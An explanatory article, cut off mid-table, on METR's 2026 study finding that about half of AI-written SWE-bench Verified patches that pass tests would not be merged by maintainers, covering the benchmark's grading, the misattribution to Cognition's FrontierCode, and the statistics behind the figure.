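# Why about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench would not be merged: METR's study and Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark

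## What SWE-bench tests, and who found that passing patches are often unmergeable

SWE-bench is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for AI models that write software. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, and a model solves it if the project's own tests pass after the model changes the code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the people who run those projects would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass. Three months later Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, launched a benchmark called FrontierCode, which grades whether a change is good enough for a project to accept. Cognition cited METR's result as one reason for building it. A headline on the news site Digg then wrongly credited the result to FrontierCode.

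### How a change gets into a project

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, usually on GitHub, and anybody may propose a change. The process usually begins with an issue, a ticket on which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. Someone then writes a patch, a set of changes to the codebase shown as lines added and removed, and submits it as a pull request (PR). Automated checks usually run first. They build the project, run its tests, and often run a linter, a tool that looks for breaches of the project's formatting and style rules. Then a maintainer, a person with the authority to accept changes, reads the patch and either accepts it or asks the author to revise it, sometimes several times. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the patch into the project's main codebase, and the maintainers are responsible for it from then on.

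That last part explains a lot of what maintainers ask for. A patch that works today but duplicates an existing function, or puts a special case where nobody will think to look, makes more work for them later. Passing the tests is roughly the minimum requirement, and much of the review is about other things.

A pull request can settle questions that the issue leaves open. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that one function accepted a setting named `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The project retired the setting instead of making it work, and had the function warn anybody who used it. Neither the retirement nor the warning was in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) recounts that the contributors arrived at the warning's wording only after some discussion on the pull request.

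### From merged pull request to benchmark task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including scikit-learn, the web framework Django and the documentation generator Sphinx. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's test files, which left about 11,400. They looked for test edits because a contributor who fixes a bug often adds a test that would have caught it.

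A script then split each pull request into a test patch, which held every change to a test file, and a golden patch, which held the rest, the human fix. The researchers rewound the codebase to just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the golden patch and ran them again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They dropped tasks whose code would not install or run. They also dropped those whose tests called functions introduced by the golden patch, because nobody reading the issue could guess the names. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

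A model attempting a task receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the golden patch. It produces a patch of its own, and the automated grader, the program that runs the tests and returns pass or fail, then goes through these steps:

1. It resets the codebase to its state before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the project's new tests from the test patch.
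3. It applies the model's patch.
4. It runs the tests and records the result of each.
5. It compares the results with two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the golden patch and passed after it, so they indicate whether the model has fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so a failure there means the model has broken something that used to work.

The model gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

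OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that expression and checks that it returns the right answer. Any patch that passes this test and the pass-to-pass tests gets full marks. In principle, that includes an ugly patch that handles this one expression as a special case.

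Tests like these do catch real errors. Jimenez and colleagues describe a Sphinx issue about how the "Other Parameters" section is formatted when a particular setting is on. The model found the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that built documentation with the setting off.

### What the grader never looks at

SWE-bench grades a patch only by running tests on it. Two patches with the same test results get the same mark, even if one is five clear lines and the other is 200 lines copied from elsewhere in the project. The grader doesn't check naming, formatting or documentation, and it doesn't penalize a model for rewriting files unrelated to the issue if the tests still pass. A project would normally want a human contributor to write tests, but whether the model writes any doesn't affect its mark because the grader uses a separate set.

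SWE-bench also misses bugs that its tests don't cover. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the grader runs only the tests in the files that the test patch touched. A patch can break another part of the project and still pass.

Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, warned in their paper that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code, because the models often wrote code that was less thorough, less efficient or harder to read than what humans wrote. When they read 11 of the models' patches closely, they found primitive Python that made little use of the project's existing code and did little to match its style. This hardly mattered in 2023, when the best model in their main comparison solved only 1.96% of the tasks. It mattered much more by mid-2025. According to Brand and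 Denain, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was by then passing between 62% and 70% of a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, depending on the software around it.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, created because the original's tests rejected good patches. The scikit-learn task, for example, has a test that requires the exact warning text the contributors settled on in the pull request discussion. The model never sees that discussion, so it could hardly pass except by luck or by having memorised the answer. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and dropped any task that at least one of them flagged as having a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

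The developers who verified the tasks rated whether the issue was specific enough and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. They did not rate how easily a bad fix could pass, though they could mention it in a free-text box if they noticed. The `kernS` test got the best possible rating, on the grounds that it would cover every valid solution. So "Verified" means that the task is fair to the model, and we can infer very little from it about whether the maintainers would want a patch that passes.

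The tasks are also small. According to Brand and Denain, the developers estimated that an engineer who knew the codebase would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' scores.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of the same kind from the data company Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories in several programming languages. The researchers left out trivial edits, and their average golden patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. To keep good patches from failing the tests, they rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements to each, and where necessary gave the model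 the function names the tests use. The best model they tried in September 2025 solved 43.6% of the public tasks.

Like SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro grades patches with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and gives no credit for readable code or a tidy patch. Some of its passing patches are probably unmergeable too. But METR's reviewers looked only at patches for SWE-bench Verified, so the figure of one half may not apply to larger tasks in other languages.

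### How METR's finding got FrontierCode's name on it

On 10 March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers, from three of the 12 projects in the benchmark, reviewed AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. METR wrote that "roughly half" of the test-passing patches, from AI agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, would not be merged. For an earlier post, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The March study instead used maintainers, who make merge decisions for their projects. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches.

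In Cognition's launch post of 8 June 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that older benchmarks test only whether code works. They correctly credit METR with finding that models with high scores often produce patches that "wouldn't be accepted by human maintainers". However, they broaden the finding slightly by applying it to "these benchmarks", meaning SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, when METR's March study covers only SWE-bench Verified. They also omit METR's condition about single attempts.

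Shawn Wang (swyx), whom the launch post thanks as an outside contributor to FrontierCode, also credited METR with the finding, but he posted that "more than half" of the passing patches were unmergeable. METR's raw figures would support that wording, but METR wrote "roughly half" after correcting for how often the same maintainers also reject patches written by humans.

Digg, which relaunched in May 2026 as an AI news aggregator (*Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation*), reproduced Wang's post under a headline that wrongly credited the finding to FrontierCode. Probably a person or program saw a striking number in a post connected with FrontierCode and assumed the number came from it. Digg then changed the headline. Its page is evidence only of the headline's wording and what people posted, so it is not a suitable source for the number.

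FrontierCode could not have produced the finding, because it grades patches that models write for its own tasks and has never graded SWE-bench outputs. More than 20 open-source maintainers built the 150 launch tasks from projects they maintain, along with the criteria for judging the results. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a newer version in October that also uses its own tasks, drawn from a wider range of repositories.

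In the launch post, Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, which may add to the confusion. A false positive is a patch that the grader accepts although it should be rejected. The figure compares how often the two benchmarks' graders make this mistake. It does not give the share of SWE-bench patches that a maintainer would merge, so nobody could work out "about half" from it.

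It matters somewhat who gets credit for the number. Cognition sells a coding agent and was launching a replacement for the benchmarks it was criticising, so a reader would be right to discount the number a little if it were Cognition's own. METR had no rival benchmark to promote. The wrong headline could also lead to double counting. Someone who had read METR's study in March and saw the headline in June could reasonably think that two groups, with different tasks and methods, had arrived at the same figure. The study and the headline both report a single measurement, which rests on the judgment of four maintainers.

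## How METR had maintainers review passing patches

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running Python tests. METR paid them by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Most of the patches they reviewed came from AI agents, and SWE-bench's automated grader had already passed about nine in ten of those.

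METR wanted to know how literally to take a benchmark score, for example whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the issues in real projects. A model might fall short for many reasons, and METR studied one of them: the benchmark uses a program to judge patches instead of a maintainer. METR kept the benchmark's tasks but had maintainers review the patches.

For an earlier study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff read 15 pull requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. This result was easy to doubt because the staff didn't maintain those projects, knew that an AI had written every patch, and didn't check how many human patches would pass the same review. The March 2026 study at least partly addresses all three problems.

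### The tasks and the patches

The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Django, the largest source of tasks, isn't one of the three. METR found that the models' pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their pass rates on all 500, so the sample isn't unusually easy or hard for the models. Similar pass rates don't show whether Django's maintainers are pickier than pytest's.

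METR used patches that Epoch AI had collected while scoring models on the benchmark, rather than running the agents itself. The patches came from five models, four of them Anthropic's, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. Of the 265 patches that passed the grader, 30 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest model), 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a separate check, METR also used 31 patches that had failed the grader, bringing the total to the 296 AI-written pull requests it mentions in its introduction.

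All five models used the same harness, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. It was not especially good, and METR notes that Epoch AI's scores tended to be lower than those the AI companies reported for the same models. In February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness and its limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly, but METR's patches date from before that. METR guesses that a weaker harness hurts a model about equally with the grader and with maintainers. If so, a better harness wouldn't much change the gap between the grader's and the maintainers' pass rates, though METR leaves the question to future research.

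### What the maintainers filled in

METR uploaded each patch to GitHub as a pull request against a private copy of the project, rewound to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers read it there, as they would any other pull request, and recorded:

- a decision, either to accept the patch or to request changes;
- the main reason for requesting changes, which could be that the patch didn't correctly resolve the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality;
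- how far the patch got towards something mergeable, from 0 to 100%;
- how long the review took;
- how long they would need to write a proper pull request from scratch;
- their confidence in the decision, from 1 to 10;
- comments in their own words.

METR included the progress rating because a yes-or-no decision doesn't distinguish a patch that needs one function renamed from one that fixes nothing. It reran the analysis with this rating, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, and got very similar results.

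METR's write-up gives no results from the questions about time and confidence. Those results would have been useful because a patch that takes ten minutes to review and would have taken two hours to write may be worth having even if the maintainer sends it back once.

### Hiding who wrote what

Some maintainers reject code that a colleague would accept. To measure how often this happens, METR randomly chose half of the golden patches and had the same maintainers review these 47 human fixes. They accepted 68% of them, and METR used this figure to adjust the agents' results.

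METR didn't reveal the source of any patch. It told the maintainers that humans had written some of the pull requests, but didn't say which ones or that the projects had already merged those. METR doesn't claim that maintainers could never identify the source. A maintainer might remember a fix that went into their own project, and an experienced reader can learn to spot patterns in AI-written code.

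Both kinds of recognition would probably make the agents look worse than they should. A maintainer who remembers merging a golden patch is likely to accept it again, which raises the human baseline. A maintainer who suspects that a machine wrote a patch may look harder for faults. Still, the maintainers rejected about a third of the golden patches, so they can't have accepted everything that looked familiar.

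Up to five models had attempted each issue, so METR also worried that maintainers might grow harsher or tired after reading several fixes for the same bug. It therefore handed out the patches in waves, with no issue appearing more than once in a wave, and later tested whether the wave number predicted the maintainer's decision after controlling for the model and the issue. METR found no sign that it did. The estimated chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

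The number of reviewers is a bigger weakness. Sphinx and pytest had one each, so every verdict on their patches is one person's opinion. For scikit-learn, METR split the patches at random between two maintainers. It doesn't report how often two maintainers of the same project would disagree about the same patch. METR calculated its margins of error by resampling the patches, so they don't account for the possibility that four other maintainers would have been stricter or more lenient. This concern is somewhat reduced because METR found a gap between the grader and the maintainers in all three projects, which one unusually strict reviewer couldn't have produced.

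### Choices that helped the agents

METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. One was to ignore the project's test requirements, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper tests.

Waiving the usual rule about tests probably helped the AI patches a lot. In the 2025 study, where METR's staff did insist on tests, four of the 15 pull requests passed the human author's tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Four is a very small number, and METR warns against comparing the two studies' results directly. The pull requests in the 2025 study were also much larger, averaging over 500 changed lines, against about 17 for the golden patches in the March sample. Still, if the maintainers had applied their usual rule, they would quite likely have accepted fewer patches, and it is hard to see how they could have accepted more.

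METR also removed leftover debugging files from some patches by hand, because nobody had told the agents to delete them before submitting. For the first few patches, it left the files in and told the maintainers to ignore them. In a real pull request, a maintainer would ask the author to remove such files.

The decisions were also hypothetical. Nobody was going to merge these patches into the live project, so maintainers might have been more generous than usual, because they would never have to look after a clumsy patch they accepted. The bonus for high-quality reviews might have made them stricter, if they thought their peers would be more impressed by a review that found problems.

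### Choices that counted against them

METR compared patches that the agents wrote in a single attempt with golden patches, which are the final versions of human-written patches after real review.

Epoch AI ran the agents to get benchmark scores and did not set them up to satisfy maintainers. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. The study did not test this, so its results describe agents working towards the benchmark rather than agents given careful instructions on, for example, scikit-learn's coding standards.

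### Choices that could go either way

The other exception to normal review was the lack of continuous integration, the automated checks that run on each new pull request. METR couldn't keep these checks working on old versions of the code, so the maintainers had no linter or test results. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests, and asked them to do their best.

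Without a full test run, a maintainer could accept a patch that breaks another part of the project, which would make the agents look better than they are. A maintainer could also reject a sound patch because they couldn't check it. Normally, a linter would also have flagged formatting problems, and the author could have fixed them before review. METR lists the missing checks among the study's limitations and doesn't say which effect is larger.

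The issues were also old. The maintainers were judging code against a long-outdated version of the project, and some may have known how the project eventually solved the problem, which could make a valid alternative look wrong. A project's standards may also have risen since then, but in that case the maintainers should have marked down the human patches too, and the adjustment for the 68% would correct for some of the effect.

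Waiving the requirement for tests probably helped the agents most, and limiting them to a single attempt probably hurt them most. These two factors bear on different questions, so no simple correction accounts for both. METR's results overstate how often an agent's first submission would go straight into a project, because a real maintainer would ask for tests, but they probably understate how often an agent could get a patch merged after a round or two of comments.

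### Counting failed patches as rejected

The maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the grader. But METR also wanted to compare the share of all tasks that the grader and the maintainers would each count as solved, so it needed a verdict on the failed patches too. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and roughly 200 of the 475 attempts failed the grader. METR counted all of these as patches that a maintainer would reject.

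This assumes that the grader has no false negatives, meaning it never fails a patch that a maintainer would have merged. METR gives two reasons for thinking this is fairly safe. The developers who screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified threw out many whose tests would reject valid fixes. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. When METR corrected its results using that rate, they hardly changed.

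The check provides only weak evidence. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random; they came from the pilot and a later check. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. Separate evidence also suggests that the benchmark contains some bad tests. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty, though that includes ambiguous issues as well as bad tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests as one reason for dropping the benchmark.

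If the grader wrongly failed some mergeable patches, METR undercounted the patches maintainers would accept and overstated the gap between the two scores. This would not affect the figure of "roughly half", which covers only the patches that passed.

### What METR does not claim

METR objects to reading a benchmark score as the share of real work an agent can do, and suggests that forecasters treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. It doesn't claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, that it compared AI with humans under equal conditions, that benchmarks are useless, or that people should stop using them to compare models.

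In its list of limitations, METR says it would like to see a study that times how long agents and humans each take to reach a finished patch. It also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. Some of what maintainers ask for exists to help human readers, and it might matter less in a project that agents mostly maintain. A patch that a maintainer turned down in this study might then be merged.

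### No repeat with newer models

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. METR has not repeated the study with later models; its *Notes* page, which lists its less polished research, including this study, showed no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. Nobody else appears to have replicated it either. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also noted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5. Commenters on the post objected that METR had included models that weren't the companies' flagships, and that it had stopped just before a jump in quality that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

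Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, seems to have some sympathy with this. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argued on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, and that at this pace even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. Today's models may well do better than the five that METR tested, but we won't know how much better until maintainers review their patches too.

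*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent check on METR's result, though it used tests instead of maintainers to judge patches. It turned comments that reviewers had made on real pull requests into constraints that a good patch should respect, and built 303 repair tasks around them, drawn from 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether it respects the constraints. Of 644 AI-written repairs that passed the first set, 221 (about 34%) failed the second. This supports the general idea that working code often isn't acceptable code, but it doesn't confirm METR's number, because maintainers can also raise objections that nobody anticipated when writing the tests.

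The merge rate of AI-written pull requests on GitHub can't replace the verdict of a maintainer who doesn't know where a patch came from, because the developers merging them are often accepting work they asked for. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) covers pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the early summer of 2026. In a sample of 2,019, the developers who opened the pull requests merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Some of those developers no doubt read the code carefully first, but often nobody else reviewed it.

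## How many passing patches were rejected: the calculation behind "about half"

METR's main result is that, on average across the five models, maintainers counted 24.2 percentage points fewer tasks as solved than the automated grader did. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is 2.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 30 points. METR adjusted this gap for how often the same maintainers reject human-written patches. Without the adjustment, it is 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

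Both figures are shares of all attempts, including those that had already failed the grader, so the 24.2 points don't mean that maintainers rejected 24% of the passing patches. To get to "about half", we have to divide by the number of patches that passed. METR charts the acceptance rate for each model but doesn't print an overall one, so we calculate it below from METR's figures.

1. The grader passed 265 of the five models' 475 attempts, or about 55.8%.
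2. The unadjusted gap is 34.9 points, so maintainers accepted a patch in 55.8 − 34.9 = 20.9% of attempts. That is about 99 patches.
3. As a share of the passing patches, this is 20.9/55.8, or about 37%. Maintainers rejected the other 63%.
4. METR divides the merged share by 0.68, because maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches. This gives 20.9/0.68 = 30.7% of attempts.
5. As a share of the passing patches, this is 30.7/55.8, or about 55%, which leaves 45% rejected.

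Wang's "more than half" fits the unadjusted 63%, and METR's "roughly half" fits the adjusted 45%.

These steps give an adjusted gap of 55.8 − 30.7 = 25.1 points, slightly more than the 24.2 METR reports. Most of the difference probably comes from corrupted patches. METR excluded about 2% of the patches for this reason, so the true number of attempts is closer to 465, which gives an adjusted gap of 24.5 points and rejected shares of 61% and 43%. "Roughly half" therefore slightly overstates a figure in the low to mid forties, though it is well within the margin of error.

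LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) mixed the two versions. It reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted rates. But it then gave the gap as 24.2 points, which is the adjusted figure, so the gap doesn't match the rejection rates.

### Why METR divides by 0.68

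The maintainers sent back 15 of the 47 golden patches. METR treats this as noise in the review and rescales the results so that golden patches score 100%. In its example, if maintainers merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted score is 50%. The grader's score doesn't change, because every golden patch passes the grader.

Many of the 15 rejections seem to have been close calls. The maintainers rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, and rated around 85% of the golden patches at 80% or higher. If all the accepted patches were in that group, about eight of the 15 rejected ones were too. Another reviewer might well have accepted them.

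Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that rejections for code quality most likely reflect the maintainer's subjectivity. The golden baseline is decent evidence against this. If subjectivity were the only cause, the maintainers should have rejected the human patches about as often, but they accepted 68% of those and only 37% of the agents' passing patches. By a rough calculation, that difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

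The adjusted figure is a ratio: maintainers accepted the agents' passing patches 55% as often as they accepted human patches. Concluding that 55% of the agents' passing patches were mergeable requires some assumptions about the mistakes maintainers make.

### What the adjustment assumes

Suppose every patch is either mergeable or not, and that maintainers sometimes get it wrong. They accept a mergeable patch 68% of the time, and they accept an unmergeable one with probability f. If a share p of the patches is mergeable, the maintainers' overall acceptance rate, a, will be:

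a = 0.68p + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f)/(0.68 − f)

This is a standard correction for an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading and makes both kinds of error.

METR's division by 0.68 is the same formula with f set to zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch. With a at 0.37, p is 0.37/0.68, or 54%, so 46% of passing patches are unmergeable. (The calculation above gave 45% because it used a less rounded value of a.) If maintainers accept one in ten bad patches, p is 0.27/0.58, or 47%, and 53% are unmergeable. If they accept one in five, 65% are unmergeable, which is more than the maintainers actually rejected. Raising f always lowers p, so METR's choice of zero is the most favourable to the agents.

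Nobody has measured f for these maintainers, but the 31 patches that failed the grader give a hint. Maintainers approved a patch for only one of the 27 issues those patches addressed. If we count that approval as a mistake, f is about 4% and the unmergeable share is about 48%. But faults are probably harder to spot in patches that pass their tests, especially for a reviewer who can't run the project's usual checks, so the true f may well be higher.

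The correction also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a mergeable AI patch as a mergeable human one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this kind of condition "judge-invariance", and it could fail here in either direction. If maintainers recognised some golden patches and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high a figure for unfamiliar code. If they would accept only 60% of mergeable AI patches, for example, the unmergeable share would fall to 38% with f at zero. But some golden patches may have real faults that the project missed the first time. Maintainers would then have been right to reject them, which would make maintainers more reliable than 68% suggests and more of the AI patches unmergeable than METR's adjustment implies.

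### How uncertain the 68% is

The adjustment is based on a small sample of 47 golden patches, and METR says its margins of error don't account for uncertainty in the golden baseline. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this kind of uncertainty. With METR's numbers and f at zero, the formula puts the unmergeable share between about 31% and 59%, with 95% confidence. The golden patches contribute more than half of the variance, even though the maintainers reviewed more than five times as many passing AI patches.

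If the maintainers had reviewed all 95 golden patches, the range would have narrowed only from 14 points either side to roughly 11. The real range is probably wider than the formula gives, because several models attempted the same issues and results for the same issue are likely to be related.

Any doubt about f makes this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.68 − f. If f is zero, a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the result, and if f is 0.2, about 2.1 points.

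So "about half" is a fair summary, but the evidence would also fit a third or somewhat more than half. It is much more certain that the maintainers accepted far fewer patches than the grader did, because the unadjusted gap doesn't depend on the golden patches.

### Other ways of measuring the gap

METR repeated the comparison in several ways, and the table gives the results with standard errors in brackets. In the last column, a positive number means the grader's score rose faster than the maintainers' merge rate or, in the third row, than the progress measure.

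| Version | Gap, in percentage points | Difference in trend, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable, unadjusted | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
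| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is several times its standard error in every row. Its size varies a good deal, though.

METR says that scores by the 80% standard in the third row are still roughly half of the grader's, but the gap looks smaller in the unadjusted numbers. By the same arithmetic as before, 43% of passing patches fell short of the 80% mark, compared with the 63% that maintainers rejected. Dividing the 57% that reached the mark by 0.85, the share of golden patches that reached it, gives about 67%, which lowers the share that fell short to about a third.

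Roughly a fifth of all passing patches were near misses, which the maintainer rejected but considered mostly complete. These patches matter more to someone who plans to have a person finish the agent's work than to someone who wants to merge it unchanged.

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance in the sample of patches. Because pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether that person was unusually strict, the project has higher standards, or its tests miss more bad patches. A different mix of projects could have changed the overall figure considerably.

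### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the grader and about eight minutes if it means that maintainers would merge the patch. For GPT-5, the figures are 39 minutes and two minutes.

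Halving the success rate can greatly shorten the time horizon, which is the task length at which METR's fitted curve shows 50% success. The curve falls as tasks get longer. When maintainers accept fewer patches, the whole curve drops, and it reaches 50% only among very short tasks. If the curve is fairly flat, even a moderate drop makes the time horizon much shorter.

METR is cautious about the size of these estimates because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and finding the 50% point requires extrapolating beyond the data. METR also says it fitted the maintainers' decisions, and doesn't mention adjusting them for the golden baseline. If it made no adjustment, the eight-minute horizon is somewhat too low. One of its charts gives the average difference between the two horizons as 27.5 hours, but the average across the five models is about 27 minutes, so "hours" is evidently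 a mistake for "minutes".

### Whether merge rates are improving more slowly

METR found that the maintainers' merge rate rose more slowly than the grader's score, by 9.6 percentage points a year after adjustment. The evidence for this slower rise is much weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The standard error also includes only the uncertainty in each model's pass rate. It doesn't account for the choice of the five models, which matters a lot.

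When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference between the rates at which grader scores and merge rates improved shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Merge rates could therefore be improving much more slowly than grader scores, or faster. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the grader's score, though that result is noisy too. METR's 95% range for the difference in time horizon doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

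Even if the difference in trend is real, it doesn't mean that maintainers were rejecting a growing share of passing patches. A gap measured in percentage points tends to widen as scores rise, even when the share rejected stays the same. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that the grader's score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had rejected a constant 45% of passing patches, the adjusted merge rate would have risen by 55% of 28 points, or about 15 points a year. The difference in trend would then have been about 13 points a year, which is more than METR found.

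*Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went further and argued that merge rates have not improved since early 2025. The blogger compared three possible trends by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each trend to the others, and checking how well it predicted the missing model's merge rate. A constant merge rate predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a gently rising line.

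Five data points are too few to support the post's conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The squared errors correspond to typical misses of about 11 percentage points for the rising line and 10 for the constant. That difference is very small, and the constant has an advantage in this kind of test because it requires estimating less from the four remaining points. The constant also had a smaller error than the step, although METR saw a large rise in accepted patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test that favours no change despite a jump that big probably couldn't have detected a smaller improvement later.

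## Why maintainers rejected code that passed the tests

Before any adjustment, METR's maintainers rejected about 63% of the patches that had passed the grader. They often objected to the code's style or structure. But in a sizeable minority of cases, the patch didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and the tests hadn't caught it.

METR ranks the three rejection reasons on its review form by seriousness. Poor code quality, which includes verbose code and breaches of the project's standards, is the least serious. Breaking other code is more serious, and failure of core functionality is the most serious. A separate category covers rejections without a documented reason.

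METR counts only the main reason for each rejection, so it would presumably put a patch that was both wrong and badly written under core functionality. The number of patches rejected mainly for bad style therefore gives some idea of how many had no worse problem, but it doesn't show how common bad style was.

### Code quality

METR published four of the reviews, two of them about code quality. In one of these two, the maintainer objected to a code comment that merely restated the code below it, according to readers in mustaphah's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026), a Hacker News thread. One reader, XenophileJKO, thought such pedantic refusals significantly weakened the findings. Another, collabs, argued that a comment like this is worse than useless, because anyone who later changes the code has to change the comment too.

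That extra work is small, but in an accept-or-reject decision a redundant comment counts the same as a broken fix. In METR's study, maintainers rated about a third of the patches they rejected as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so complaints as minor as the one about the comment probably account for no more than a third of rejections. Maintainers thought the other rejected patches still needed a good deal of work.

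A commenter called yorwba read the maintainer's remark in the same review as calling out obvious AI "slop". If so, hiding who wrote the patches didn't fully work in this case, although the code comment would have been just as redundant if a human had written it.

Verbose code is harder to fix than a stray comment. In the same thread, cornstalks described asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in METR's study, for Rust code that extracts column names from database queries. The result worked but was about 480 lines long and hard to follow. When cornstalks asked for specific simplifications, the model produced over 600 lines. The user then cut the code by hand to fewer than 230. This is one person's experience with one task, but all three versions would have scored the same on any test of their output.

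### How the reasons changed from model to model

METR charts why maintainers rejected each model's patches but doesn't state the percentages. It describes the main changes in words, and the time horizons it calculated for each model fit that description fairly well.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Time horizon, by the grader | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
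| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
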